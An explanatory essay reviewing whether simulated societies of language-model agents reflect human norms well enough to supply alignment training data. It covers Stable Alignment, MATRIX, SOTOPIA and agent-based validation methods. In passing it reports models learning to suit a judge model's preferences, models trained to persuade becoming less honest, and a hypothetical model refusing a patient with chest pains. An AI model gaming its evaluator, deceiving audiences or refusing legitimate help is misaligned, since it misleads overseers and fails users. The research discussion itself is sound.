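# Do simulated societies of language models reflect human norms well enough to train on?

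## What is being validated: norms, simulated societies and the training signal

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from an enormous amount of writing, and its developers then train it further to behave as they want. They can pair requests with good replies and adjust the model's internal numbers until similar replies become more likely. They can also have people compare two replies to the same request and mark the better one. The developers use these marks to train a second model to score new replies, then adjust the language model towards replies that score well. Much of a chatbot's behaviour, such as when it refuses or how bluntly it disagrees, comes from these examples and preferences. A normative training signal is data or reward that teaches a model which behaviour is acceptable.

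Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, paid 751 Americans an average of $3.73 each to judge eleven ways of splitting ten dollars in a simple game, or about 34 cents a judgement. Covering the situations an assistant meets would cost far more, because they are much more varied and the right answer may differ between countries and change over time, so judgements would have to be collected repeatedly. Some researchers have therefore used language models in place of people. They have a simulated society of models act, criticise and rate one another, then train a model on the result, as in the 2023 method Stable Alignment. The saving is worth having only if the simulated society's norms are close to those of real people, and it is not obvious how to show that they are.

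### A town of twenty-five agents

A simulated society is a set of language-model agents that interact as stand-ins for people, each usually with a persona and a memory. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code that composes the prompts, keeps track of what has happened and calls the model repeatedly, with no person stepping in between calls. An agent's persona is text that the harness puts in the prompt, and a single model can play every inhabitant of a town.

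The best-known early case is Smallville, a small town modelled on the video game *The Sims*. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) populated it with 25 agents, all running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model long since overtaken. Each agent started from a one-paragraph description. For example, John Lin keeps the pharmacy, loves to help people, and lives with his wife Mei, a professor, and their son. The harness split this paragraph into phrases and stored each as an initial memory. At every step of the game clock, the model wrote a sentence saying what John was doing, a server turned the sentence into movement on the map, and a description of what was happening within his sight was added to his log.

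That log soon grew too long to fit into a prompt, so the harness scored each memory by how recently the agent had last used it (the score decayed by a factor of 0.995 per game hour), how important it was (the model rated this from 1, for brushing one's teeth, to 10, for a break-up), and how close it was in meaning to the current situation. It rescaled the three scores to run from 0 to 1, added them up and put the memories with the highest totals into the prompt. Two or three times a game day, the model also drew general conclusions from recent events, and the harness added these conclusions to the log as memories. When two agents talked, what one said became an observation for the other, and the model used the listener's memories to write the reply.

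Words like "invite" and "decide" are shorthand for this machinery, as Park and colleagues point out. Still, the agents did things nobody had scripted. The researchers gave one agent, Isabella, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party. Two game days later, 13 of the 25 agents knew about it, and five of the twelve she had reached came.

Park and colleagues had 100 people watch a replay of an agent's life and rank interview answers by how believable they were. The full agents ranked first, ahead of versions with parts of the memory switched off and human crowdworkers writing in character. These rankings measure how convincingly the agents played their parts, but nobody compared Smallville with a real town. The researchers warned against using such agents as a substitute for human input in studies.

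The agents sometimes got norms wrong. A few walked into an occupied one-person bathroom, apparently because dormitory bathrooms usually hold several people, and some entered shops after closing time. Isabella rarely rejected suggestions for her party that had nothing to do with her character, such as a Shakespeare reading or a networking event, and she later described herself as very interested in literature. Park and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests, made the agents too polite and cooperative overall. If so, a model that learned politeness and cooperation from Smallville would be learning a chatbot habit produced by earlier training rather than how people behave.

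Training on such a society also requires an observer to provide ratings. In Smallville, people outside the simulation did the rating. Paying them cost about $750, while the simulation cost thousands of dollars in model use. Models have since become far cheaper to run, so it now makes economic sense to have agents do the rating too.

### What a social norm is

Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, defines a social norm by what its followers expect of one another. They have empirical expectations, meaning that they believe enough people in the relevant group conform. They have normative expectations: they believe that enough of those people think one ought to conform, and may sanction those who don't. And they have a conditional preference, which is to say that they prefer to conform provided that they hold both beliefs. A customer who waits her turn at a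 bakery is following a norm, in this sense, if she would stop waiting in a shop where everybody pushes forward and nobody minds. A sanction is any response that penalises a violation, from a frown to a fine. (Bicchieri also counts praise and status as positive sanctions.)

A social norm without the normative expectations is a convention, such as putting the fork to the left of the plate. People follow it because others do, and someone who deviates alone mostly harms himself. A rule that people follow whether or not others do is a moral norm. Bicchieri observes that "nobody else pays" is a passable excuse for not paying one's dues, but few would accept a similar excuse from a soldier who killed prisoners.

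The definition does not include personal opinion. Everyone in a group may dislike a norm but keep following it because each person mistakes the others' compliance for approval, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. When people's own convictions conflict with normative expectations, Bicchieri predicts that they will act on the expectations. To test a simulated society for a norm against queue-jumping, researchers would therefore have to ask an agent what it predicts others would think of queue-jumping, not what it thinks itself. They would then have to change the evidence about those others in the agent's prompt and see whether its behaviour changes too.

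Hadfield and Weingast (2012), in *What is Law?*, model a seller who deals with two buyers in a world without police. Only a boycott by both buyers would deter the seller from cheating, but each buyer has a private notion of what counts as cheating, so the boycott will fail unless something public, such as a ruling by village elders or a merchants' guild, settles which acts are wrongful. Their subject is law, which they distinguish from norms that grow out of practice, but the idea applies to norms too. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether an agent can learn the unwritten rules of a simulated community, defines a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by sanctions that everyone can observe. An agent in its grid world can physically take a forbidden step, but it then gets a red cross that all the other agents see.

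I find no conflict between these accounts, but they call for different evidence.

Bicchieri's account of norms focuses on what agents expect of one another, while Hadfield and Weingast's focuses on which acts draw sanctions and whether bystanders join in sanctioning them.

Researchers also separate the descriptive norm, what people in a group commonly do, from the injunctive norm, what they approve or disapprove of. At a crowded bar, most customers may edge forward out of turn even though most of them think they shouldn't. Both kinds of norm differ from a mere regularity. Commuters all open their umbrellas when it rains, but each does it to stay dry, and nobody disapproves of someone who doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes the regularities that norms produce as ones that social sanctions and pressure keep in place, so people's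 reactions when someone breaks a pattern help show whether a norm is behind it. In training data, transcripts of what agents do convey descriptive norms and ratings convey injunctive ones, and a simulation could get either right without the other.

### How researchers measure norms in people

Bicchieri's definition exposes a weakness in asking people for their own opinions. Krupka and Weber (2008), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, avoided it. Their participants read about a situation, such as someone finding a wallet in a coffee shop, and rated each possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". Afterwards, the experimenters drew one action at random and paid $5 to everyone whose rating of it matched the most common rating in the session. A participant who wants the money has no reason to report a private view,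 and can best predict the others' answers from what everybody knows everybody thinks. Krupka and Weber define a norm as this shared judgement.

They tried the method on the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide $10 with a stranger. In the standard version, the decider starts with all the money and may give some away. In a "bully" version, each person starts with $5 and the decider may give or take. The possible outcomes are the same in both versions, but the 115 raters most often judged a $6–$4 split in the decider's favor "somewhat appropriate" when the decider had given $4 and "somewhat inappropriate" when the decider had taken $1.

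Krupka and Weber then put the ratings to work in a simple formula for how much a person values an action *a*:

u(a) = V(π(a)) + γN(a)

Here π(a) is the money the action brings, V the value the person puts on that money, N(a) the action's appropriateness rating, and γ how much the person cares about norms. Given the ratings, the formula predicts more equal splits in the bully version, where taking even a little is frowned upon. A separate group of students played for real money, each in only one version. Excluding the few who gave away more than half, 18 per cent split equally in the standard game and 37 per cent in the bully game. A second prediction, that those who did not split equally would more often take everything in the bully game, got only weak support (52 against 41 per cent). Ratings from people who never played therefore predicted, at least in part, how others played, and it is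 fair to hold simulated ratings to the same standard.

The method has held up reasonably well. In a follow-up, *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) got stable ratings whether they asked deciders, recipients or uninvolved third parties. Huffman and colleagues replicated the difference between giving and taking, whether or not they paid participants for matching. They also found that about half of the participants in the Krupka–Weber condition misunderstood the task at first, and that behaviour in these games was best predicted by simply asking people how appropriate an action was. They caution that asking directly may work less well where a norm is controversial and people want to look good.

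The method gives weaker evidence of a human norm when the raters are agents. Strangers whose ratings match must be drawing on something they share, probably a norm. Twenty-five agents that run on one model already share the model, so they could match one another almost perfectly on a norm that no human group has ever held. Their agreement means little until somebody compares their ratings with people's.

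### From a simulated society to a well-behaved model

Suppose that a developer trains a model on the ratings of a simulated society and wants to argue that the society was fit for the job. The full argument makes four claims:

1. Single agents answer questions as people do.
2. The agents' interaction unfolds as people's does.
3. The ratings extracted from that interaction match people's judgements.
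4. A model trained on those ratings behaves in ways that people find acceptable.

Studies of silicon sampling, the use of prompted language models in place of survey respondents, provide evidence about the claim on single answers but little about the other claims. A queue at a bus stop shows how much the claims can differ.

Simulated agents could answer questions about a norm as people do but behave differently when they interact. For example, ten agents in a queue, interviewed one by one, might be as likely as people to condemn pushing in and to predict that they would object. Yet when an eleventh agent walks straight to the front during the simulation, the others might respond politely instead of objecting. This is plausible given Isabella's inability to turn down a suggestion.

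Now suppose the interaction goes as it might at a real stop. A woman tells the intruder off, two others back her up, and he apologises and goes to the end of the line. A rating agent reads the transcript, marks the woman down for her sharp tone and gives the intruder a high score for his graceful apology. People who had watched the scene would have sided with her. Modellers call a simulation operationally valid when it is accurate enough for its stated purpose. This one might be valid for predicting how often people push in but useless as a source of ratings.

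A model can learn the wrong behaviour even from ratings that agree with people's. It may condemn queue-jumping in every story it is given, yet when a user asks for an early doctor's appointment, book a slot the surgery was holding for patients on its waiting list. Or it may learn the rule too rigidly. If nobody in the simulation had an emergency, the model could refuse to help a man with chest pains ask to be seen first, even though hardly anyone would call that refusal acceptable.

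A model can also turn out well when the earlier claims are false. Its original training text contains many descriptions of queues and of people who jump them. Almost any further training that rewards considerate replies might bring out that knowledge, even if the agents at the bus stop behaved strangely.

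## Training studies: what a better-behaved model shows about the society that taught it

Researchers who train a model on a simulated society usually judge the method by how the trained model behaves. If people approve of that behavior, the last of the four claims holds. The earlier claims are about the society, and people's approval of the model supports them only if a society with the wrong norms would probably have produced a worse model.

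### Stable Alignment

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) presented Stable Alignment in *Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society*. The survey *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (2024) gives it as the first example of drawing training signals from simulated social interaction. Liu and colleagues started from the idea that people learn norms from how others react to them, while language models learn alone from text. They built Sandbox, a ten-by-ten grid with an agent in each cell, and populated it separately with text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4, three OpenAI models that newer ones have long since overtaken.

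The agents worked through 9,662 questions from an Anthropic dataset that records which of two chatbot answers people preferred. A typical question is how to steal money from a cash register without getting caught. The agent that receives it looks up its answer to the most similar question it has seen, then drafts a reply consistent with that answer. Some of the other agents rate the draft from 1 to 7 and give reasons. The agent revises its draft to get better ratings and stores the new version in its memory. Observers, which have no memory and all run on ChatGPT, rate the answer before and after the revision, and their ratings go into the training data. Raters give one score for alignment with "shared social values" and another for engagement, meaning how much they would like to keep talking to the agent.

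Sandbox simulates much less of a society than Smallville does. The prompt for drafting an answer gives the agent a number between 1 and 100 and its earlier answer, but no name, job or character, so the hundred agents on a grid differ mainly in what they remember. They only answer questions and comment on answers. The simulation can therefore contain norms about what to tell someone who wants to rob a till, but no agent can commit a robbery or punish one.

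The three grids yielded 169,000 training samples. The project's code page, *Stable Alignment*, by agi-templar, gives the breakdown:

- 48,800 imitation samples, which set differently rated answers to one question side by side;
- 94,600 self-critic samples, which pair an answer with the feedback it received;
- 25,600 realignment samples, which attach a poor answer to a question and ask for a better one.

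Liu and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta, on the three kinds in that order. They started with a version that could already follow instructions, and kept it out of the simulation to avoid model collapse, the loss of variety when models train repeatedly on model output.

### How a rating becomes a push

In the imitation and realignment stages, training adjusts the pupil to lower this quantity:

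J = J_best + λ Σᵢ max{J_best − Jᵢ + (r_best − rᵢ)M, 0}

J_best is the pupil's loss on the highest-rated answer to a question, which is higher when the pupil assigns that answer a lower probability. Jᵢ is its loss on each worse answer, r_best and rᵢ are the ratings, M is a constant, and λ (0.2 in the experiments) is the weight on the second part. Lowering the first part makes the best answer more likely. The second part makes each worse answer less likely, until its loss exceeds the best answer's by a margin that depends on the ratings.

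Suppose, using invented numbers, that three answers to the cash-register question are rated 7, 6 and 2, and M is 0.5. The pupil's loss is 2.0 on the best answer and 2.8 on each of the others, a margin of 0.8. For the answer rated 6, the required margin is (7 − 6) × 0.5 = 0.5, so its term is zero and training doesn't push the pupil away from it. For the answer rated 2, the required margin is (7 − 2) × 0.5 = 2.5, so its term is 2.0 − 2.8 + 2.5 = 1.7 and training keeps pushing the pupil away from it. The total loss is 2.0 + 0.2 × 1.7 = 2.34.

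If the raters had given the worst answer a 5 because of its polite tone, the margin it needs would drop to 1.0, its loss term would drop to 0.2, and training would almost immediately stop pushing the model away from it. Because the rating determines how far the model being trained must move away from an answer, this mistake would leave instructions for theft nearly as likely as before.

The formula uses only the differences between ratings of answers to the same question, so adding a point to every rating changes nothing. Uniformly generous raters would therefore do no harm, but raters who favored a particular kind of answer would, as in the bus queue example, where the rating agent gave high marks to the intruder's graceful apology.

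### What the results compare

People rated the trained models' answers to 200 test questions from 1 to 10. Stable Alignment scored 7.35, ChatGPT 7.72, and plain fine-tuning, which only imitates the society's good answers, 6.31. Liu and colleagues also made an adversarial version of the test by attaching a bad answer to each question, to try to make the model produce more of the same. On this version Stable Alignment scored 8.23, ChatGPT 8.43 and plain fine-tuning 3.49. On a test called Moral Stories, Stable Alignment chose the moral action over the immoral one in 78 per cent of cases, compared with 47 per cent for plain fine-tuning.

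In a separate preference study, crowdworkers compared two models' answers side by side and said which was better aligned, with 1,000 judgements for each pair of models. Stable Alignment beat every rival except ChatGPT. They rated it at least as good as ChatGPT 66 per cent of the time on the ordinary questions and 69 per cent on the adversarial ones. In an earlier preprint of the same title, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 as the judge, and it ranked the methods in the same order on the adversarial test.

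These gains are large, and people confirmed them. But the rival training methods also used Sandbox data, so the gap between 8.23 and 3.49 reflects two ways of learning from the same society. We can learn little about the society itself from that gap, however wide it is.

The adversarial gain also comes partly from training on the test's format. Realignment samples attach a bad answer to a question, as the adversarial test does. Without the realignment stage, the adversarial score falls from 8.23 to 6.59.

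### Whose norms the agents applied

The prompt tells an agent to rate an answer's alignment with shared social values, and specifies that such an answer should be harmless, unbiased, honest and helpful. Bicchieri's account of norms would support asking about shared values instead of the agent's own opinion. But Liu and colleagues hoped that norms would emerge from discussion, and the prompt gave the raters the main ones in writing before the discussion began.

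The people who compared the trained models received the same three criteria in their instructions. Their verdicts show that the model trained on the simulated society learned to meet those criteria, but not whether people would use them without being told to, or how they would weigh harmlessness against helpfulness when the two conflict.

Liu and colleagues never compare the society's ratings with people's ratings of the same answers in the paper or its appendices. They could have done a simple version of this check with Anthropic's dataset, which already records which of two answers a person preferred. The agents could have rated both answers, and the researchers could have counted how often the person's choice got the higher rating.

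If they had done so, the agreement might have been good even without social interaction, because OpenAI had used human preferences to train GPT-4, text-davinci-003 and the ChatGPT observers before Liu and colleagues used them in Sandbox. Liu and colleagues acknowledge some of the problems with relying on such models. They warn that publicly available models may mostly reflect mainstream values, that those values may be out of date, and that representing marginal groups may require models trained on those groups' own writing. They worked almost entirely in English, and they treat norms as fixed.

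### The teacher behind the society

A simpler explanation of Stable Alignment's results is distillation, which means training one model on the output of another, usually stronger, model so that it picks up the other's behaviour. Capable models that already behaved well wrote answers, criticised them and rated them, and a small model learned to do the same. If this is right, the grid, the neighbours and the memories are a way of getting a lot of varied text out of the capable models. Liu and colleagues come close to saying this when they compare their results with earlier work in which small models became safer by learning from large ones.

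Several details in the appendices are consistent with the trained models having learned from a single teacher. Liu and colleagues tried their method on models whose scores on the ordinary questions ranged from 4.34 for LLaMA to 7.33 for the larger of two Google models. After training, all of them scored between 7.30 and 7.55, a little below ChatGPT, though any shared dataset might pull models towards a common level. The wording of one refusal also suggests that the teacher was a language model, since no human society teaches its members to say "As an AI language model". Liu and colleagues criticise models that recite safe answers about being an AI language model, and their own model rarely opens that way, but it used those words when refusing to give a tester the next step in a bank robbery.

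Two of their experiments come close to testing the explanation. In one, the grid contained only agents trained without a reward model, such as text-davinci-002. The model trained on the simulation did almost as well as before (7.31 against 7.35). This is some evidence against the idea that the agents were passing on their own preference training. But the paper does not say whether the ChatGPT observers were also removed, and even an agent without such training can follow a prompt that lists the criteria.

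The other experiment replaced the hundred agents with one. The results were as follows, with higher scores better in both rows:

| Test of the LLaMA pupil | Before Stable Alignment | One agent as teacher | Full society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, rated on ordinary questions | 5.49 | 7.22 | 7.35 |
| Robustness to toxic prompts | 10.6 | 11.5 | 13.7 |

A single agent produced 93 per cent of the gain on the first test but only 29 per cent on the second. When a newer LLaMA was trained, the shares were 91 and 39 per cent. So something about the full simulation helped with toxic prompts. Liu and colleagues think it was the chance to improve, since a lone agent gets no feedback and its answers don't get better. If they are right, the benefit may come from revision, which doesn't require a society. An agent that criticised and revised its own answers as many times as the agents in the full simulation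 did might have matched their result, but Liu and colleagues don't report testing this.

### One model in every role

Distillation from a stronger model can't explain all of the improvement, because a model can also improve without one. Pang, Tang and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation*. A monopolylogue is a play in which one actor takes every part. In their simulator, MATRIX, one model with no safety training plays all the people and objects and also manages the scene.

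The model would first draft an answer to the cash-register question, perhaps a helpful plan for the theft. It would then invent a few characters, such as the thief, the shop's owner and a cashier who might take the blame, and split the plan into steps for the thief to carry out. After each step, the stage manager checks that the action is possible, notes what harm it could do and decides which characters would notice. Those characters react. When the scene ends, the stage manager summarises the consequences, and the model reads the summary, criticises its draft and writes a better one. Pang and colleagues then fine-tune the same model on the revised answers and the simulated scenes, so that it behaves better without running a simulation each time.

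The method worked well by the usual tests. With GPT-4 as the judge, the trained model beat one trained by Stable Alignment in 73 to 80 per cent of comparisons on four sets of test questions, and lost in 4 to 13 per cent. In 875 human ratings, a 13-billion-parameter version was rated better than the GPT-4 of the time at handling harmful requests. Scenes with more characters and more interactions led to more harmless answers.

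Pang and colleagues attribute this to the simulation activating knowledge of norms that the model already has from its original training. They don't credit it to an accurate picture of society. A model that writes out what happens to the cashier is more likely to use what it knows about theft. The scene only has to bring up the relevant harm, so the model being trained learns the same lesson even if the simulated owner flies into a rage where most owners would quietly call the police.

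Their theoretical analysis also doesn't depend on the characters reacting as people would. They prove that, under certain assumptions, critiques tailored to a scene lead to good answers at least as often as one fixed critique written in advance. One assumption is that the critiques from a scene together work at least as well as any single one of them.

The results from MATRIX make it hard to judge a simulated society by the behavior of the model trained on it. MATRIX produced a better-behaved model than Sandbox did, although its society had at most four characters, all played by an unaligned model, and Sandbox had a hundred agents. Neither team compared its simulation with people, so there is no reason to believe that MATRIX's society was more realistic, and its model's advantage must come from something else.

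Most of the same researchers then built a far larger simulation for another purpose. In *Synthesizing Post-Training Data for LLMs through Multi-Agent Simulation*, Tang, Pang and colleagues (2024) created 1,000 agents from anonymised profiles of real X users, each with a memory of past posts and a set of life goals. They sorted the agents into 200 groups of similar people, because people tend to talk to others like themselves, and let them pursue their goals. A second program, MATRIX-Gen, turned the scenes into requests that someone might make of a chatbot. In one, an IT manager learning data science asks how to tune a model that predicts cars' fuel economy. After training on 20,000 of these requests with answers, Llama-3-8B beat Meta's chat version of the model on two common benchmarks. Meta's version had trained on more than ten million examples.

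Here the simulated society supplies the requests, and an already aligned model writes the answers. The requests might be varied and useful even if the agents' norms were very different from human norms. The benchmark results are therefore reasonable evidence that the simulation can produce useful requests, but they provide little evidence about whether its norms are realistic.

### When a model grades its own pupils

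In the SOTOPIA projects, people and a model rated the same conversations, a comparison missing from Stable Alignment. *SOTOPIA* (2023) is a role-playing environment in which two agents pursue private goals. In one scenario, Sam wants his friend Mia to join a weekend trip, but she has already said no. *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) used the environment for training. GPT-4 invented new scenarios, played both characters and rated from 0 to 10 how far each character achieved its goal. A small model, Mistral-7B, learned to imitate the best-rated conversations. It then held its own conversations, which GPT-4 also rated, and trained on the top fifth.

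Wang and colleagues tested each version in 28 hard conversations, which both GPT-4 and human annotators scored. The last two columns give the scores for social rules, which range from −10 (worst) to 0 (no violation).

| Agent | Goal, GPT-4's score | Goal, people's score | Correlation on goal | Rules, GPT-4's score | Rules, people's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.76 | −0.46 | −1.57 |
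| Trained on its own conversations | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.86 | 0.00 | −0.89 |
| Trained on GPT-4's conversations | 4.82 | 3.55 | 0.73 | 0.00 | −0.61 |
| Trained on GPT-4's, then its own | 5.71 | 4.29 | 0.58 | −0.18 | −0.46 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.86 | −0.04 | −0.21 |

Compared with people's ratings, GPT-4 overrated the untrained model's success by about a third of a point and the fully trained model's by 1.4 points. It rated the trained model nearly as high as itself, but people still rated that model a full point below GPT-4. GPT-4 and people also agreed less about which conversations went well, with the correlation between their scores falling from 0.76 to 0.58.

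Selection explains most of this. A rating from GPT-4 depends partly on how well the conversation went and partly on GPT-4's own preferences. Training on only the top-rated conversations therefore teaches the model both to converse well and to suit those preferences, and GPT-4 also scores the test. A society that rates its members and passes on the best-rated behaviour would have the same problem.

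The scores for social rules are more directly relevant to norms. Human raters found fewer violations after training, and this improvement was statistically significant even with 28 conversations (p = 0.004), whereas the improvement in reaching goals narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059). So a model can learn to break fewer social rules from training that rewards only success. But GPT-4 was more lenient than people towards every agent in the table, and it found no violations in two sets of conversations where people found some, so a model can't learn to avoid those violations from GPT-4's ratings.

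The human scores also need care. Wang and colleagues discarded and replaced about a fifth of the annotations because two annotators had disagreed strongly about the same conversation. This makes the averages less noisy, but where people dispute a norm, a valid simulated society should reproduce that disagreement too.

*Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) refined the training signal by scoring each remark. GPT-4o reads a finished conversation, scores the outcome and judges what share of the credit each remark deserves. A remark that earns half the credit in a conversation scored 9 gets 9 × 0.5 = 4.5. Each remark gets such a score for reaching the goal, maintaining the relationship and gaining knowledge, and the reward is the average of the three after rescaling. The reward leaves out social rules, although SOTOPIA has a scale for them.

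GPT-4o scored the resulting model almost a full point above a SOTOPIA-π model (7.81 against 6.84), and people scored it half a point above (5.89 against 5.41). Its advantage over a version trained on goals alone was 0.60 in GPT-4o's ratings and 0.09 in people's. Yu and colleagues argue that their model has not just learned what its judge rewards, because the gains held up with five different judges and five different conversation partners. That rules out a quirk peculiar to GPT-4o, but all five judges were language models, which may share preferences, and the human raters saw much less improvement. Encouragingly, people and GPT-4o agreed better about which of this model's conversations went well (a correlation of 0.87) than they did about earlier models' conversations.

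Yu and colleagues also consider whether their model's gains came from distillation. On the hard scenarios it scored 7.17 and GPT-4o scored 6.97, and they reason that a model that merely copied GPT-4o could at best have matched it. This is a good argument against copying of behaviour. However, GPT-4o also supplied the ratings used in training, and a model can recognise a good remark that it would not have made itself. A model trained on those ratings may well outperform GPT-4o, especially when GPT-4o does the scoring, but it has still learned GPT-4o's idea of a good conversation.

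Other recent work changes either the goal or the source of the ratings. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated audiences, which made the models less honest. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proposes to train a model first on human evaluations and then in a sandbox that rewards only finishing the task, and to repeat the training in the reverse order. The experiment would show how well the norms a model has been taught survive later pressure. Because people do the evaluating, it would not test whether a simulated society could replace them.

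### Separating the society from the teacher

A model's good behaviour after training on a simulated society may be only weak evidence that the society's norms are accurate. Suppose that 90 per cent of societies with accurate norms produce a well-behaved model, and that 80 per cent of inaccurate ones do too, because the model that plays the agents and writes the answers is already well behaved. Someone who thought the society was 50 per cent likely to be accurate should then raise that estimate to only 53 per cent after seeing a well-behaved model. These figures are invented, but the training studies give no reason to think that the real rate for inaccurate societies is low. MATRIX suggests that it may be high even without an aligned teacher.

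A more informative experiment would use a norm that differs between groups of people and on which the teacher has a default. For example, dinner guests might be expected on time in one country and half an hour late in another, while the teacher recommends punctuality by default. Researchers could have this teacher simulate a society for each country, using personas that mention the country but not the norm, and then train two identical pupils, one on each society, with equal amounts of data. Both pupils will tell a guest to be punctual if they only absorb the teacher's defaults, but the second will suggest arriving late if the societies matter.

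Training two more student models would show where such a difference came from. One would learn from the teacher model working alone, with no persona but with as many rounds of revision as the societies had. The other would learn from agents that have the personas but never interact. If the second student also suggests coming late, the teacher had already learned the custom and the persona was enough to bring it out, so the interaction added nothing. Repeating the experiment on several norms would be worthwhile, including some that probably appear rarely in the teacher's training data.

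A difference between the pupils would show that the society taught them something, though what it taught might be wrong. To check, researchers would need people from each country to rate the same answers as the agents, preferably by predicting one another's ratings for money, as Krupka and Weber's participants did. The agents' ratings should match people's in the differences between answers to the same question, because the Stable Alignment formula uses only those differences. Huffman and colleagues paid about 34 cents per judgement, so having ten people rate each of a thousand answers would cost about $3,400.

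## Empirical validation in agent-based modelling, and how language-model simulations measure up

Social scientists were building artificial societies, and debating when to trust them, decades before agents used language models. They usually use agent-based models, which are simulations where group patterns arise from the behaviour of individual agents. In the best-known example, which Thomas Schelling published in 1971, households move when too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. The town becomes sharply segregated even if every household would be content on a mixed street.

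The households in Schelling's model have no incomes, landlords or children, and his purpose didn't require them. Robert Sargent, who wrote standard guidance on testing simulations, asked only for operational validity, meaning that a model is accurate enough for its purpose in the situations where people intend to use it. Researchers can therefore validate a model for a particular use, but not certify it as realistic in general. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) applies this standard to societies of language models.

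### Checking the parts and checking the results

Modellers first need to verify a simulation, which means checking that the program runs as designed. If the harness cut off every message after twenty words, for example, agents at a bus stop would never see the end of a longer complaint, and their indifference to queue-jumping would be the result of a bug. Larooij and Törnberg note that researchers who tried to replicate older agent-based models almost never could, and that some published findings came from software errors. Validation means checking whether the design itself resembles the world well enough, which it may not even if the program has no bugs.

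Input validation tests a model's assumptions about individuals, for instance whether an agent objects to a queue-jumper as often as a person would. Output validation compares the whole model's results with real-world data, such as how much queue-jumping declines over a month. The choice between them often depends on what data is available. *Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models* (Windrum, Fagiolo and Moneta, 2007) distinguishes records of individual agents over time from aggregate series, which are sometimes all a modeller has. A modeller with only a monthly count of queue-jumpers can check the model's output but has little data for checking how individuals react.

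Modellers also calibrate, which means adjusting a model's settings until its output fits the data. Almost any model will fit if it has enough settings, and Fagiolo, Windrum and Moneta listed this over-parameterisation among the field's open problems. Modellers can address it by holding back some data and testing the calibrated model on that. One team whose work Larooij and Törnberg reviewed started its simulated shoppers from part of real customers' Amazon histories, then compared their purchases with the rest of those histories. Most teams using language models only reword the prompt, usually to make the agents more believable.

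Finally, a modeller can use sensitivity analysis to check whether a result holds when things that shouldn't matter are changed. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. The persona always described a strategic player out to maximise its payoff. When it was written as a bullet list instead of a paragraph, agents running on GPT-5.2 cooperated 76 percentage points less often. Changing the format had about as large an effect with Claude Haiku 4.5, roughly half as large with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and almost none with DeepSeek-V3.2. Whether a model trained on these games learned to cooperate might therefore have depended on how the persona was formatted.

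Such checks cost money. Larooij and Törnberg found that most of the studies they reviewed ran their simulation once. They estimate that a run with 100 agents and 100,000 model calls cost $100 on GPT-4.1 at June 2025 prices. Trying ten values for each of two settings, with ten runs per combination, would have cost $100,000. (They give half a million, but 1,000 runs at $100 come to $100,000.)

### Why a matching outcome is weak evidence

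Joshua Epstein, a pioneer of agent-based modelling, summed up its ambition in the motto that if you didn't grow it, you didn't explain it. On this view, a researcher explains segregation by writing down rules for households and showing that segregation follows. Read literally, the motto makes growing a pattern necessary for explaining it, but not sufficient, and Epstein accepted that different rules might grow the same pattern. Modellers call this equifinality. Schelling's rules produce a segregated map, but so do lenders who refuse mortgages in Black neighbourhoods, and a reformer can't tell from the map alone which cause to tackle.

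Norms are especially vulnerable to this problem. Suppose 2 per cent of passengers push in at a real bus stop, and three simulated stops reproduce that figure. At the first, agents wait because they expect the others to object. At the second, they wait because the prompt describes them as considerate. At the third, the harness nearly always boards agents in order of arrival, whatever they try to do. Only the first has a social norm in Bicchieri's sense. If the researchers moved the agents to a shop where everybody pushes forward and nobody minds, those from the first stop would give up waiting and those from the second would keep waiting. Models trained separately on these two societies could inherit that difference, which cannot be detected from the 2 per cent figure.

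A language model may also reproduce a pattern because its training data described it. Matching a single number does little to narrow down the possible explanations. Modellers can narrow them down by, for example, requiring a model to reproduce several patterns at once (pattern-oriented modelling) or comparing independently built models (docking).

### What thirty-five studies did

Larooij and Törnberg searched the Scopus database on 27 March 2025, found 209 papers, and checked the reference lists of those that passed a first screening. They kept studies in which several language-model agents influence one another and the stated aim is to simulate human social behaviour. They dropped work on completing tasks, general software frameworks and agents that act alone. They sorted the remaining 35 studies, including Smallville and SOTOPIA, by how the researchers had validated them.

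| Kind of validation | Main method | Secondary method | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement by people or models | 12 | 2 | Crowdworkers try to tell simulated Reddit conversations from real ones |
| Well-known social patterns | 14 | 6 | Agents in an epidemic stay at home, roughly as people did during COVID-19 |
| Data from people | 12 | 4 | Agents play a bargaining game that people have played in experiments |
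| Similar models | 2 | 5 | Researchers set a cheaper version of Smallville's agents beside the original |
| Internal consistency | 1 | 3 | Researchers vary the prompt and see what kind of network forms |

The first column adds up to more than 35 because some studies had more than one main method. About half of the studies included some objective comparison with outside evidence, which Larooij and Törnberg count as progress over older agent-based models. But 22 relied mainly on subjective assessment, including 15 that relied on it entirely. When researchers measured the difference between simulated and human conversation, the agents' replies were longer, more polite and more articulate, even though human readers often struggle to tell the two apart.

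Some teams used a language model as the judge. In one study, GPT-4 had to tell AI answers from human ones, although earlier research had found such models unreliable at this task. This approach is circular because a judge that has learned the same habits as the agents will accept those habits as human. For example, if both treat constant politeness as normal, the judge is unlikely to flag a simulated queue in which nobody ever complains.

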